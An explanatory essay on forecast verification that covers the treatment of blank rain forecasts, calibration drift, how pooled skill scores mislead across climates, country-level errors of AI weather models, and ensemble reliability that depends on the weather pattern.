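### Blank forecasts, shifted hours and shared storms

The Weather Service web page that Bickel and colleagues used did not display a 0% chance of rain, and usually did not display 10% either. They counted every blank as 0%, as they thought most users would. This makes the forecasts look drier than they were.

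Blanks that stood for 10% forecasts can explain only part of the six-point bias at three days in the warm season. To explain all of it, 60% of the forecasts would have to have been blank, and every blank would have to have stood for 10%. The published mean and variance imply that no more than about 60% were blank, and some of those must have been real zeros. Blanks could explain all of the 1.7-point bias at one day in the cool season, since only 17% of the forecasts would have to have been blanks that stood for 10%.

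A blank could also mean that the Weather Service had not posted a forecast. In the West, it posted no four-day probability almost 97% of the time. In a conference paper on the first year of data, Bickel and colleagues also counted those blanks as 0%. With them included, the four-day forecasts averaged 9.7%, while it rained 22.8% of the time. Counting missing forecasts as 0% probably caused much of that 13-point bias, and the 2011 paper omits the four-day forecasts. If some three-day forecasts were also missing, part of the three-day bias is false for the same reason.

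The treatment of blanks is less of a worry for the ranking, because it worsened the Weather Service's score and the Weather Service still came first. If it rained after 10% of the hidden 10% forecasts, counting them as 0% raised their average Brier score by 0.01.

The forecasts also covered different hours. The Weather Channel's ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time everywhere. The Weather Service fixed its period in universal time, so its forecasts ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. Eastern Standard Time, or 4 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the Pacific coast. Bickel and colleagues collected all the forecasts at 6 p.m. Eastern time, so on the Pacific coast The Weather Channel's forecast period began 16 hours later, compared with 13 hours for the Weather Service's.

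This should have helped the Weather Service most in the West, especially at one day. But it lost there, so this advantage can't be why it won elsewhere. The comparison is fairest in the Northeast, where the hours match except during daylight saving time, when they are one hour apart. The Weather Service led there by 5 to 9 points in the cool season. The different hours could explain its losses in the West, since rain between 4 and 7 a.m. counted for one provider and rain between 4 and 7 p.m. for the other.

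One storm can wet dozens of stations at once, so same-day results are not independent. The Weather Service's 222,717 next-day forecasts for the cool season came from only about 364 days, or roughly 610 stations a day. If all of a region's 30% forecasts on one day counted as a single case, and each region had such forecasts on 200 days, the observed frequency in each region would have a standard error of about 3 points. The 17-point gap between the East North Central region and the Southeast would still be far too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the 4-point gap between the South and the Southeast.

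The 54 comparisons are not independent, because neighbouring regions share storms, the three lead times cover the same days, and the two years include only two winters and two summers. Although 50 wins out of 54 is strong evidence about those two years, it is therefore weaker evidence about the next two.

### Calibration results go out of date

The Weather Channel's record covers two periods, so it shows how long a calibration result can last. Here is its average bias at each lead time, with the two seasons combined:

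| Days ahead | 2004–06 (points) | 2008–10 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| 3 | +3.1 | −2.3 |
| 4 | +2.5 | −2.7 |
| 5 | +2.1 | −2.9 |
| 6 | +1.9 | −3.2 |
| 7 | −1.5 | −4.6 |
| 8 | +5.2 | +2.6 |
| 9 | +2.1 | +1.9 |

The bias in forecasts made three to six days ahead changed sign after the first period. Bickel and Kim had concluded from that period that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, especially in the warm season. A user who lowered the five-day forecasts by two points in 2009 to correct for this would have made their average bias worse.

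Some of the change may come from the different samples. The first study gave equal weight to 42 cities and included only one full warm season, while the second used 734 stations. But the first year of the second record already had a bias of −2.9 points three days ahead and −3.5 points six days ahead, which suggests that the negative bias did not come from one unusual year. The error at 20% also persisted, with rain following only 6% to 13% of next-day forecasts of 20% in 2008–10, depending on the region and season.

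Bickel and colleagues also compare skill between the two periods, and report that the earlier scores were slightly higher in the cool season and lower in the warm season. Their comparison seems to be off by a day, because the earlier scores they list for one day ahead, 44.3% in the cool season and 22.5% in the warm season, are the same-day scores from the 2008 paper. When the same lead times are compared, next-day skill rose in both seasons, from 39.2% to 42.0% in the cool season and from 19.4% to 33.0% in the warm season.

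The Weather Service has since changed how it makes its forecasts. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) describes a system that combines the output of many weather models. For the contiguous United States, it now supplies the official forecast for days four to seven, to which people make only minor edits, and the starting point for the forecast for earlier days. For temperature, the system corrects each model for its recent errors, generally those of the past 60 to 120 days, and gives more weight to models that have done well. When the season changes, these corrections can make the forecast worse. In the first heat wave of the year, they still reflect errors from late winter and spring, and can push forecasts that are already hot even higher.

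The Weather Service doesn't correct rain probabilities this way, because the correction needs a reliable analysis of the true state, which it has for temperature and precipitation but not for the probability of precipitation. Experts choose the weights instead, in decisions that Manikin and Rudack call "very subjective". The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance effective April 30, 2026* (2026) announced that one of the methods for computing these probabilities, which had weighted all models equally, would now favour the more detailed ones.

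Version 5.0 went live on May 5, 2026, and another upgrade was planned for that autumn, according to the Meteorological Development Laboratory's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026). The previous version had been in use only since May 27, 2025, according to the laboratory's *NBM Versions* page. Not every upgrade affects rain forecasts, but a version that lasts a year provides one winter and one summer of data, half of what Bickel and colleagues had. The Weather Service may therefore replace a version before an analyst has enough cases to check each region and season.

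The public can see more about the forecasts than about their calibration. In September 2026 the National Weather Service announced that a public website for precipitation probabilities would leave its experimental phase around October 1 (*Experimental Probabilistic Precipitation Portal will Transition to Operational Status*, 2026). The Weather Prediction Center's *WPC Verification* page, last updated in April 2025, gives monthly Brier scores for rain probabilities three to seven days ahead, from March 2024 to March 2025, and shows their improvement over statistical guidance. Its charts for 12-hour probabilities, the kind that Bickel and colleagues studied, stop in December 2019. The page lists no reliability diagram for rain probabilities and no breakdown by region, so a reader can't use it to check how often rain follows a 30% forecast in Minnesota. An undated NOAA plan would add several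 measures of probabilistic forecasts, including checks of reliability, to the agency's online Verification Viewer.

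## How scores pooled over different climates mislead

The skill scores in the last two sections measure how much a forecast improves on the base rate. Base rates differ between climates, so the score for a pool of cases from several climates depends on which base rate the analyst uses. If the analyst uses a single base rate for the whole pool, forecasts can look skilful when they reflect only the differences between places.

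Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, worked out how pooled scores mislead after each had seen suspicious results. Hamill had published a curve that made wind speed forecasts for five days ahead look much more skilful than experience suggested. Juras had questioned an unexpectedly high score in a study of rain forecasts.

### Two islands with unpredictable weather

A hypothetical planet is covered by ocean except for two small islands. Nobody there can predict the weather, so the best a forecaster can do is say how often each kind of weather occurs on their island. The daily maximum temperature is normally distributed on both islands, with a standard deviation of 1 in arbitrary units. Its mean is +1 on the first island and −1 on the second. The event to forecast is a maximum temperature above zero, which happens on 84.13% of days on the first island and 15.87% on the second.

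Each forecaster gives the local base rate every day. A constant forecast of the base rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is the same on both islands:

0.8413 × 0.1587 = 0.1335

If the analyst pools equal numbers of days from the two islands, the event happens half the time. The reference is then a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, and the pooled skill score is

1 − 0.1335 / 0.25 = 0.47

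Neither forecaster can tell a warm day from a cold one, and each has zero skill when measured against the base rate of their own island. Pooling the scores from both islands makes the forecasters seem to have removed nearly half of the error.

The false skill grows as the climates move apart:

| Mean temperatures | Base rates | Pooled skill score | Skill on each island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
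| +0.5 and −0.5 | 69% and 31% | 0.15 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | 84% and 16% | 0.47 | 0 |
| +2 and −2 | 98% and 2% | 0.91 | 0 |

These values are exact for forecasters who know their base rate. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each island and estimated each day's probability from 100 random draws from the local climate. Using random draws lowers the scores by a point or less.

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated on both islands. The event happens after 84% of the 84% forecasts and 16% of the 16% forecasts, so the forecasts would stay calibrated however the two islands were mixed. The skill score is misleading because it compares them with a 50% forecast, which nobody on either island would make.

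In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, the false skill appears as resolution. The observed frequencies differ from the overall frequency of 0.5 by 0.3413, and the square of this difference is 0.1165, or 47% of the reference score. They differ only because one can tell from the forecast which island it is for. In slides about their paper, Hamill and Juras give an extreme example, in which every 0% forecast is for a place where the event never happens and every 100% forecast is for a place where it always does. The reliability diagram is perfect and the forecasts are as sharp as possible, but the skill might properly be zero.

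In their slides, Hamill and Juras also respond to the objection that the pooled score is correct and merely uses a different climatology as the reference. They agree that the score can be calculated this way, but they think it shouldn't be, because readers will draw the wrong conclusions from it. Whether the objection has any force depends on what the user knows. A forecast of 84% is informative to someone who has no idea which island they are on, and 0.47 is a fair measure of how much it helps them. It is not a fair measure for most people who want a weather forecast, because they already know where they are.

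The inflation also makes skilled forecasters harder to compare. Suppose a new method reduces the Brier score by 20% on both islands. When the means are +1 and −1, the pooled skill score rises from 0.47 to 0.57, about half the real improvement. When they are +2 and −2, it rises only from 0.91 to 0.93.

The same effect may have raised The Weather Channel's scores. Bickel and Kim measured skill against one base rate for all 42 cities. If the frequency of rain varied among those cities with a standard deviation of seven percentage points, a forecaster who always gave each city's own frequency would have had a skill score of about 3%. That is small compared with the 36% for same-day forecasts, but it is as large as the 3% left after relabelling at seven and eight days, so those longer-range forecasts may have reflected almost nothing except the difference between wet and dry cities.

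Other scores have the same weakness. The relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate (the share of events that had a warning) against the false alarm rate (the share of non-events that had one) as the probability needed for a warning varies. The area under the curve is 1 for perfect forecasts and should be 0.5 for forecasts with no skill. On the pooled islands with means of +1 and −1 it is 0.84, because warning every day on the first island and never on the second catches 84% of the events, with false alarms on 16% of the non-events.

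### Simpson's paradox

The two islands are a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data disappears or reverses in every subset. Suppose the islanders issue yes-or-no forecasts at random, saying "yes" as often as the temperature is above zero on their island. On the first island, the temperature is above zero after 84% of the "yes" forecasts and also after 84% of the "no" forecasts. On the second island, both figures are 16%. In the pooled data, however, the temperature is above zero after 73% of the "yes" forecasts and 27% of the "no" forecasts. Forecasts and outcomes are related there only because both depend on the island, which Hamill and Juras call a lurking variable.

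The warning against pooling has been traced to two classic papers. Cochran wrote in 1954 that tables of counts may be combined only if the probability of the event can be assumed to be the same in all of them. Simpson's 1951 condition was stricter, and also ruled out combining tables when the forecasts are more skilful in some subsets than in others. There are tests of whether tables can be combined, but they assume that cases are independent, and forecasts for neighbouring places tend to be wrong at the same time.

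Pooling can even reverse a ranking. In this invented example, provider A has 10% skill everywhere and provider B has none, but they serve different places:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from places with a base rate of 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Cases from places with a base rate of 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Skill in each kind of place | 10% | 0% |
| Pooled Brier score | 0.189 | 0.088 |
| Brier score of the pooled base rate | 0.242 | 0.120 |
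| Pooled skill score | 22% | 27% |

Provider B finishes five points ahead even though it has shown no ability to predict the event. Its Brier score is lower because it mostly forecasts for places where the event is rare. The skill score is meant to correct for that, but B still scores higher because each provider's forecasts are compared with a single base rate for two very different climates.

This reversal can't happen if both providers forecast the same cases. Each provider's pooled Brier score is then an average of its scores in the strata, with the same weights for both, so a provider that does better in every stratum also does better in the pool. Pooled scores on shared cases can still misstate the size of the lead, or suggest the wrong provider is better for a particular place.

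### Places with variable outcomes dominate the pool

Pooling can give two places unequal influence on a score even when their average weather is the same. Hamill and Juras show this with a second pair of islands, both with a mean temperature of zero, where the event is a temperature above 2. On the first island, the standard deviation is 1 and the forecasts are random. On the second, forecasts and observations have a correlation of 0.9, and the standard deviation ranges from 1 to 3.

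They score yes-or-no forecasts with the equitable threat score. This starts from the number of hits a (the event was forecast and happened), false alarms b (forecast but did not happen) and misses c (happened but was not forecast). It then removes the hits that random forecasts would get:

equitable threat score = (a − r) / (a + b + c − r), where r = (a + b)(a + c) / n

Here n is the number of cases and r is the expected number of random hits. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and random forecasts are supposed to score 0. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives an invented example of a year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms and 23 misses. Random forecasts would get about 34 hits, so the score is 48/109, or 0.44.

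When both islands have a standard deviation of 1, they score −0.002 and 0.420, and the pooled score is 0.193, close to the average. When the standard deviation on the second island is 3, its own score rises to 0.533, so the average of the two islands is 0.27. But the pooled score jumps to 0.499. Temperatures above 2 now occur on 26% of days on the second island and still only 2% on the first, so the second island supplies almost all the hits. (The paper puts its share at over 98%. The first island's hits seem to have a misplaced decimal point in the printed table, and the row and column totals imply a share of 99.8%.)

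Pooling could also understate skill, if the good forecasts were on the island where the event is rare, but Hamill and Juras found that overstatement is more common in practice. One reason is that "no heavy rain" is already an accurate forecast where heavy rain is rare, so a modest error is enough to make the skill score negative. A forecast with the same error can still improve on the base rate where heavy rain is common. The places with the best scores therefore tend to dominate the pool.

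### Heavy rain in the United States

Hamill and Juras examined how much this matters for real forecasts, using precipitation forecasts for the contiguous United States from January and February of 1979 to 2003. The event was more than 5 mm of precipitation in 24 hours, forecast one to two days ahead on a grid with about 32 km spacing. One model and one method produced all the forecasts, so changes in the forecasting system can't explain the result.

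The US National Weather Service commonly computed the equitable threat score from a single table of hits, misses and false alarms for the whole country. This method gave a score of about 0.415. Hamill and Juras then sorted the grid points into six classes by how often more than 5 mm fell there and scored each class separately. The average score, weighted by the number of grid points in each class, was about 0.28. Using more than six classes did not raise it noticeably, and their slides give the same figure for the average over individual grid points.

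The pooled score was nearly 50% higher than the average over places. A map of the scores shows why. They were highest in the Southeast and along the West Coast, where heavy winter rain is common, and much lower in the northwestern Great Plains, where such rain is rare. Most grid points scored well below 0.415.

An agency that cares equally about each episode of heavy rain, wherever it falls, has reason to give rainy places more weight. But it should still compute the random hits place by place. Using a single table means assuming that random forecasts would be spread evenly over the country, so the forecaster gets credit for knowing that the Southeast is wetter than Montana. On the first pair of islands, with means of +1 and −1, that assumption alone gives random forecasts an equitable threat score of 0.30.

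### Four remedies

Hamill and Juras offer several ways to avoid these errors. One is to compute the reference score by stratum. If stratum k has nₖ of the n cases, and a constant forecast of its own base rate has the Brier score Rₖ, the reference for the pool is

R = Σ (nₖ / n) Rₖ

The skill score is then 1 − B/R, where B is the Brier score of all the forecasts. For the first pair of islands, R is 0.1335, the same as B, so the skill is zero, as it should be. In the example with two providers, provider A has a skill of 10% and provider B has a skill of 0%.

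This does not cure the unequal weighting. One can rewrite 1 − B/R as an average of the skill scores in the strata, in which each stratum's weight is proportional to nₖRₖ. A place with a base rate of 50% therefore counts about five times as much as one with a base rate of 5%. The second remedy is to average the skill scores with weights that depend only on the number of cases:

skill = Σ (nₖ / n) (1 − Bₖ / Rₖ)

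Here Bₖ is the Brier score of the forecasts in stratum k. In a small example from the slides, the two formulas disagree. At two locations the forecast chance of more than 5 mm of rain is 5%, and both stay dry. The base rate at the first location is also 5%, so the forecast has no skill there. At the second, the base rate is 25% and the skill is 0.96. The first formula gives 0.923 and the second gives 0.48. The second location almost determines the first formula's result because the reference error there is 25 times as large.

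The third remedy is to change the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere. On the islands, one could forecast whether the temperature will be above the local median instead of above zero. Similarly, *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) scores the chance of above-normal conditions, meaning the top third of what the same grid point had on the same day of the year from 1981 to 2010. The base rate is then one third at every grid point. The drawback is that the forecast is now for a different event. A farmer worried about frost needs the chance of a temperature below freezing, and the local median may be far from freezing.

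Hamill and Juras recommend checking that base-rate forecasts get zero on any score before using it. This takes little effort and would expose the problem in some current practice. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI model that produces ensembles of forecasts, measures the model's Brier skill against one fixed probability for all locations. This does no harm if the event is a temperature above a local percentile, because the base rate is the same everywhere. But if the event is a cyclone nearby, a forecaster who only knew where cyclones usually occur would score above zero.

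All the remedies that divide the data leave fewer cases in each stratum. A base rate estimated from the same few cases fits them too well, which makes the reference hard to beat. With 10 independent cases in a stratum, a forecaster who gave the true base rate would appear to have a skill of about −11%, and with 30 cases about −3%. The problem is worse for rare events. If the base rate is 5%, there is a 21% chance that the event never occurs in 30 cases, which makes Rₖ zero and the skill score undefined. The average of skill scores is sensitive to such strata, but they barely affect 1 − B/R. An analyst with little data may therefore prefer 1 − B/R despite its uneven weights.

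It also helps to take the base rates from a longer record than the forecasts cover. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a study of northern tropical Africa, uses the previous 30 years at the same location and includes the two days on either side of each date. This gives 150 past values instead of 30, and forecasts based on the 150 values were better. The paper cites the warning from Hamill and Juras but argues that the climate hardly changes over five days. For a satellite record that covers only 1998 to 2014, it uses every year except the one it is checking.

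### AI weather models, country by country

AI weather models learn to forecast from decades of past weather. Their developers mostly report the root mean square error (RMSE) over the whole globe. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) presents a software package that breaks this global error down by territory (usually a country), United Nations subregion, the World Bank's four income groups, and land or water.

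They applied it to six models published between 2022 and 2024: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, NeuralGCM, Spherical CNN and a model by Keisler. The forecasts started every 12 hours throughout 2020 and extended up to ten days ahead. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), as the true weather. They scored the temperature at a pressure of 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up, and the geopotential at 500 hPa, which describes the pattern of high and low pressure higher in the atmosphere.

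All six models had uneven errors in all four groupings. The table gives the gap in temperature error between the best and worst groups, in kelvins (one kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius). The middle columns are for GraphCast, and the last column gives the range across the six models.

| Sorted by | Groups | 12 hours | 3 days | 7 days | 10 days | 10 days, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
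| Territory | 231 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.86 | 4.51 | 3.91–4.97 |
| Subregion | 23 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.49 | 4.08 | 3.53–4.32 |
| Income group | 4 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.37 | 2.06 | 1.60–2.12 |
| Land or water | 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00–0.13 |

The gaps between territories, subregions and income groups grew quickly after about three days. From about a week onwards, FuXi had the smallest gaps in all three groupings. The pattern was similar for geopotential. Converted to the height of the 500 hPa surface, GraphCast's gap between income groups grew from 8 cm at 12 hours to 59 m at ten days, compared with 49 m for FuXi at ten days.

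The rows aren't directly comparable, because the gap between the best and worst groups tends to be larger among 231 groups than among four. Some territories also cover very few cells on a coarse 1.5-degree grid. Masi and Balestriero repeated the analysis without outlying groups, and the gaps shrank only a little.

Lead time can change which places get the worse forecasts, as well as the size of the gap. At 12 hours, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries, though NeuralGCM's geopotential errors were a marginal exception. By 48 hours the order had reversed, and every model had larger errors in richer countries. GraphCast's temperature forecasts were better over land than over water for the first week and worse afterwards, so a test of only seven-day forecasts would have found almost no difference.

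### Larger errors or more variable weather

The SAFE results measure the size of errors, not calibration. The forecasts Masi and Balestriero tested each give a single temperature without a probability, so they can't be plotted on a reliability diagram. Even for probability forecasts, a larger RMSE would not imply worse calibration, because a calibrated forecaster makes larger errors where the weather is more changeable and gives wider ranges to match.

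Much of the gap at long lead times could come from the weather itself. Suppose the temperature at some place varies around its seasonal average with a standard deviation of A. Always forecasting the average gives an RMSE of A. A forecast that varies as much as the real weather but is no longer correlated with it does worse, because the two variances add. Its RMSE is √2 × A, or 41% more. ECMWF calls this the error saturation level. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* describes errors as levelling off towards the difference between two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. As the lead time grows, the error at each place therefore depends less on the model and more on how variable the local weather is.

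Many rich countries are in the middle latitudes, where temperatures vary more from day to day than in the tropics. GraphCast's ten-day gap between income groups was 2.06 K. If A were 1.5 K larger in the rich group than in the poor one, saturated errors would differ by 2.1 K, enough to explain the whole gap. Always forecasting the local average would then produce a gap of only 1.5 K, smaller than that of any of the six models, so a forecast with no skill would be the fairest by this measure. The same reasoning may explain part of FuXi's advantage, because a model that smooths its long-range forecasts toward the average will have smaller errors in variable places.

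Hamill and Juras's check would catch this kind of result. A base-rate forecast has a nonzero gap, so the gap alone can't show that a model treats one group of countries worse than another. Masi and Balestriero mention the anomaly correlation, a common measure that does not depend on the scale of the variations, but they emphasise RMSE because it is closest to what the models are trained to minimise and most papers report it.

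ForecastWatch, a company that rates weather forecasts, found that forecasts are most accurate in the tropics. The geographical pattern reverses when forecasts are scored by how much they improve on assuming that the current weather will continue. That improvement is greatest in a corridor from near St. Louis to Quebec and New Brunswick, where the weather changes a lot.

At 12 hours, most of the models did worst in poor countries, which variability can't easily explain. Thin observing networks are a more likely cause, since a forecast needs an accurate starting state. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* reports a much larger gap between rich and poor countries for conventional forecasts. On average, temperature forecasts seven days ahead in high-income countries are more accurate than those one day ahead in low-income countries. The paper attributes the gap both to how predictable the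 weather is and to poor countries having fewer weather stations and weather balloons.

That finding is the opposite of SAFE's result beyond two days. The two studies tested different forecasts, but the data used as truth may also matter. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that where stations are sparse, observations constrain ERA5 much less and it relies more on the model that fills the gaps. All six AI models learned from ERA5, so they could reproduce its errors and still score well when checked against it. A test against instruments avoids this. A team led by Ciira wa Maina built a forecasting system for Africa on GraphCast and compared its results with measurements from more than 100 observatories. Russo (2026) calls the result "a sobering outcome".

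Another way to remove the effect of local variability is to compare two models at the same place, since the weather is the same for both. *Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) compares ECMWF's AI model with its physics-based model this way, counting the grid points where the AI model had the lower error. The AI model was better across most regions and income levels, but on average it did best in densely populated areas with high incomes.

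ECMWF's own check did not clearly confirm the income effect. *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025) compared near-ground temperature forecasts for summer 2025 outside the tropics. The AI model was again better at more than half of the grid points. Its advantage depended mainly on whether the terrain was flat in the northern hemisphere, and on whether the point was over land or sea in the southern hemisphere. The signals for income and cities were weaker and seemed to follow the general pattern for land. The researchers want more days of data before drawing firm conclusions about these small groups.

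### How common sorting is

Masi and Balestriero conclude that evaluations of AI weather models rarely break errors down by place, and that those that do use crude regions. WeatherBench 2, the standard benchmark, can compute errors by region, but only for rectangular ones. One earlier evaluation used 20 overlapping regions from ECMWF's scorecards, and the 17 geographic ones leave out large parts of California, Brazil, eastern Africa and other populated areas. The models are also trained to reduce an error averaged over the whole globe. If the errors are squared before averaging, an error of 4 K counts 16 times as much as one of 1 K, so places with variable weather dominate the training as they dominate a pooled score.

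The word "rare" needs some qualification, because Ben Bouallègue and his co-authors describe season, lead time and geographical domain as standard categories, and ECMWF routinely evaluates its AI model by them. Sorting by country, income or terrain is newer. Still, the finding shows that not everyone who verifies weather forecasts sorts them thoroughly. Meteorologists have recommended sorting since at least the 1980s, but a developer can still present a new global model mainly through one average for the whole planet.

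## Ensemble forecasts that are reliable on average but not in every weather pattern

A single run of a weather model gives one temperature but doesn't show how uncertain it is. To get probabilities, weather centres run an ensemble, a set of forecasts (members) that start from slightly different states because nobody knows the current state of the atmosphere exactly. Some centres also make random changes to the model's physics to allow for its flaws. The members diverge over time, faster in some weather than in others. If 35 of 50 members predict rain next Tuesday, the forecast chance of rain is 70%. Centres use the same method for forecasts from hours to seasons ahead.

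An ensemble is reliable if the real weather behaves like one more member. Meteorologists mostly check this by comparing spread with error and by drawing a rank histogram.

### Spread, error and rank

Suppose the n members are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ², and the real temperature is another draw from it. The real temperature differs from the centre of the distribution by σ² on average, in squared terms. The mean of the members differs from it by σ²/n. These two deviations are independent, so they add:

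expected squared error of the ensemble mean = σ² + σ²/n = σ²(n + 1)/n

With 50 members, the correction for ensemble size is only 2%, so over many forecasts the typical error of the ensemble mean should be about the same as the spread (the standard deviation of the members). If the error is larger, the usual interpretation is that the ensemble is overconfident.

To make the rank histogram, the analyst sorts the members from coldest to warmest and notes where the observed temperature falls among them. With 50 members there are 51 possible ranks, and if the ensemble is reliable, each should occur about 2% of the time, so the histogram should be flat. A slope suggests that the forecasts are too warm or too cold. Analysts usually interpret a U shape as too little spread, because the observation falls outside the ensemble too often. They usually interpret a dome as too much spread.

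### A trough over the Rockies

Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2018) found in *Flow-Dependent Reliability* that the spread and error of ECMWF's ensemble now largely match to at least ten days ahead for the large-scale flow at middle latitudes, averaged over all weather situations in the year. In 1996 they matched for only about two days, according to the slides *Flow-dependent reliability* (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2017).

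The match broke down in one weather pattern, a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains with warm, moist air ahead of it. Large clusters of thunderstorms tend to form there. They are hard to predict, and they disturb the jet stream, which carries the effects to Europe several days later. Researchers had noticed the pattern in the average starting conditions of 584 six-day forecasts for Europe that went badly wrong.

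In *Using ensemble data assimilation to diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability*, Rodwell (2016) compared the 54 forecasts that started from this pattern between November 2013 and May 2015 with about 1,000 others. Five days ahead, the squared error near Western Europe was over 15% larger than in the other forecasts, but the ensemble variance was slightly smaller. This suggests overconfidence, but the gap between error and variance in the 54 cases was not statistically significant. The causes of errors are also hard to trace at day five, because errors from many sources have spread and interacted by then.

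Rodwell therefore looked at forecasts only about 12 hours ahead. At that range errors in the observations matter too, so he used an extended version of the comparison, which he calls a reliability budget:

squared departure = bias² + ensemble variance + observation error variance + residual

The departure is the difference between the ensemble mean and an observation. Each term is an average over many cases. If the ensemble is reliable and the assumed observation errors are right, the residual should differ from zero only by chance.

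For winds measured by aircraft at cruising height, the residual around the Great Lakes was significant and roughly twice the ensemble variance. Taken at face value, this residual means the variance should have been three times as large, and the spread about 1.7 times as large. Rodwell thinks observation errors are unlikely to explain the residual, because aircraft measure wind accurately and took many measurements in the area.

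An average over all forecasts would barely show this shortfall, because the 54 cases are only 5% of the total. If the ensemble variance were the same in every case and error matched spread perfectly in the other forecasts, a shortfall of this size would make the pooled error only about 5% larger than the spread. The other forecasts also had a small but significant residual, so for these winds at 12 hours the ensemble was not quite reliable even outside the pattern. The ten-day match is for the flow at a lower level.

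The evidence is weaker for warm conveyor belts, in which warm, moist air rises ahead of a cold front. Rodwell and his co-authors compared 50 such events with 87 cases without one. The residual for surface winds was positive but not significant. For humidity, the system assumed observation errors larger than the whole departure, so the budget could not show whether the spread was right.

Satellite temperature measurements from August to November 2011 suggested that the ensemble's spread was too small in regions of thunderstorms and too large under clear skies. Turning off the random changes to the model's physics made the spread worse in the thunderstorm regions and better in the clear ones, so no single setting for the whole globe could have fixed both errors. Rodwell (2018) reports in *How can we make ensemble forecasts more skilful?* that ECMWF has since made changes to address the clear-sky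 problem.

He also explains why a reliability diagram would have been little help in finding these faults. A 70% chance of rain forecast five days ahead may reflect doubt about whether a storm will form or whether showers will break out on the day. If rain follows only half of those forecasts, a modeller can't tell from the diagram which process to work on.

Rodwell (2018), in *Exploring a Practical Path to More Skilful Ensemble Forecasts*, points out that ordinary but frequent weather may contribute more to overall unreliability than the pattern with the largest error. That pattern is therefore not necessarily the most urgent to fix. A pattern must also occur often enough to be tested, so Ferranti, Corti and Janousek (2014), in *Flow-dependent verification of the ECMWF ensemble over the Euro-Atlantic sector*, used only a few recurrent patterns when they sorted forecasts by the initial flow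 over the North Atlantic.

### Why sorting by outcome misleads

Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017), in *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, distinguish between sorting by the forecast (days with a high forecast chance of rain), by the observation (days on which it rained) and by an outside condition (winter days, or days with a trough over the Rockies). They show that sorting by observation produces rank histograms that are far from flat even when the forecasts are calibrated.

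Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 1,000 days, and it rains on 700 of them. If an analyst keeps only the rainy days, it rained after 100% of the 70% forecasts, so the forecaster looks badly underconfident. If the analyst keeps only the 300 dry days, the forecaster seems to have predicted far too much rain. Any calibrated forecaster would get the same two results, so the analyst learns nothing about this one from them.

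The same thing happens with temperature. Suppose a day's departure from normal is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The best possible forecast is the predictable part. On days that turn out 6 degrees warmer than normal, that forecast averages only 3 degrees above normal. If the unpredictable part has three times the variance of the predictable part, the forecast averages 1.5 degrees above normal. Even the best possible forecast will therefore be too close to normal, on average, for days that turn out extreme, and the error will be larger where the weather is harder to predict.

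This matters because people mostly ask how good a forecast was after something has gone wrong. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, warn that judging forecasts only on extreme events is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when little of the variation is predictable. It also rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk. Suppose the chance of a severe storm is 5% every day. On days with a storm, a forecaster who gave 5% has a Brier score of 0.90, and one who forecasts a storm with certainty every day has a perfect score of 0. Over all days, the first forecaster scores 0.05 and the second 0.95.

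*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, whose managers then ask whether the forecast predicted such high demand. If they ask only on days when they sell out, a forecaster gains by exaggerating the chance of extreme demand, because nobody checks the forecasts for other days.

For tests of calibration, the resulting rule is that someone must be able to tell, when the forecast is issued, which stratum it belongs to. A perfect forecaster would already have used that information, and so would be calibrated within the stratum. A failure there is then a real fault, the kind that conditional calibration rules out. Season, region, lead time and the weather pattern at the start all satisfy the rule. Someone interested in severe storms can select all the days with a high forecast chance of one, whether or not it came.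 (Sorting by outcome is still the way to work out a hit rate.)

Rodwell's study of the trough follows the rule. The 584 failed forecasts were selected by outcome, but he used them only to find the pattern. He chose the 54 test cases by their starting conditions, and from different dates to avoid misleading results. It is less clear whether the warm conveyor belt cases follow the rule. They were the 50 strongest events by a measure based on air that rose a long way within two days. If the researchers traced that air through the weather that followed, the selection used information that nobody had at the start, and a reliable ensemble could look faulty as a result.

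### When the ensemble itself defines the stratum

For rank histograms, the rule is necessary but not quite sufficient. Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz showed in *Rank Histograms of Stratified Monte Carlo Ensembles* (2012) that grouping a reliable ensemble's forecasts according to its own members can make the ensemble look unreliable.

An extreme case is an ensemble with one member, at a place where the weather is unpredictable. The forecast and real temperatures are independent draws from the local climate, so the real temperature is higher than the forecast half the time. If we keep only the days on which the forecast was above the local median, the real temperature is higher on just a quarter of them, because we have picked days on which the forecast happened to be warm. Bellier and his co-authors still recommend sorting by forecast for rank histograms, but they propose a graphical test to detect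 such artefacts.

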